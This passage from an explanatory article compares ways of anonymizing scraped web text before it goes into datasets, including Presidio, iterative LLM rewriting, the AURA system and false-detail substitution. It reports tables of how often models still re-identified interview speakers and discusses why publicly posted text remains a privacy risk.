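|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98 | 32 |
| Presidio | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1, one request | 26 | 58 | 19 |
| Repeated rewriting, full list of details | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Repeated rewriting, a third of the list | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| Repeated rewriting, Presidio's list | 56 | 84 | 26 |

In repeated rewriting, one model guesses personal details from the text, another rewrites the passages that revealed them, and the two steps repeat. This worked far better than any other method when the researchers specified exactly which details to look for, but it lost most of its advantage with a partial or general list. A web page can contain any kind of detail, so a dataset builder can't list them all in advance.

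*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents AURA, a system that makes a new list of potentially identifying details for each text. A model with web search finds the details. Other models then rewrite only the risky passages and choose the version that reveals the least, breaking ties by which loses the least content. The researchers tested AURA on 53 real interviews whose speakers an agent had already identified, and had three models try to identify them again. To measure lost content, they checked how many of 4,758 pairs a model could still recover, where each pair joined a fact about a speaker to a point from the interview.

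| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One request, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One request, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting, fixed list | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, list made for each text | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word changes with a strict privacy limit (ε = 10) | 0 | 0% |

AURA beat the older rewriting method on both measures, but it lost about a quarter of the content. It also needs a web search and many model calls per text, which rules it out for billions of pages. Li and colleagues warn that a stronger model may identify people whom these three missed.

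Replacing true details with false ones is another option. Wen and Li found that this lowered models' average accuracy in identifying people from 75% to 34%, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. The method also adds false statements to the dataset. Changing only the writing style is even less effective. When Pham and colleagues applied tools that make people's writing styles more alike, matching worked almost as well as before, probably because people keep writing about the same subjects.

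Rewriting also protects people less when the text comes from the open web, because anyone can find the original by searching for a few surviving phrases. For this reason, Pilán and colleagues had to tell their students to ignore the fact that the judgments were online. Unlike interviews that only the researchers hold, a scraped forum post has this problem for as long as the forum keeps it up.

### Text that was already public

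Defenders of scraping can reply that the teacher's post was on the web before anyone put it in a dataset, and that anyone determined to find its writer could use the forum. This is largely right for pages that are still online. In the interview test, the researchers ran four models both with and without web search, and all four named more speakers correctly with it. Large crawl archives also hold many of the same pages, so each further dataset adds less than the first did.

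But a dataset keeps the post after the teacher deletes it. Brown and colleagues point out that a model trained on the old version can then act as an archive. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms restrict bulk downloads and limit how fast anyone can collect users' posts, but neither measure helps once someone has published the posts in a single file with the staff lists and race results that link them to a name.

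Models can also identify people from what they learned in training. Three open models in the interview test named the right person in 15 to 28% of the interviews without web search. These people had sought attention online, and the rate for a chemistry teacher would surely be much lower. Still, the test shows that a model can connect a description to a name without repeating a memorised passage, so a search for copied text would not detect this ability.

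Since filters can't reliably find indirect identifiers, a dataset builder who wants to protect the people those details could identify has to decide which sources to collect. Leaving out a recovery forum would protect its members without any detector, but it would also discard thousands of posts that identify nobody.
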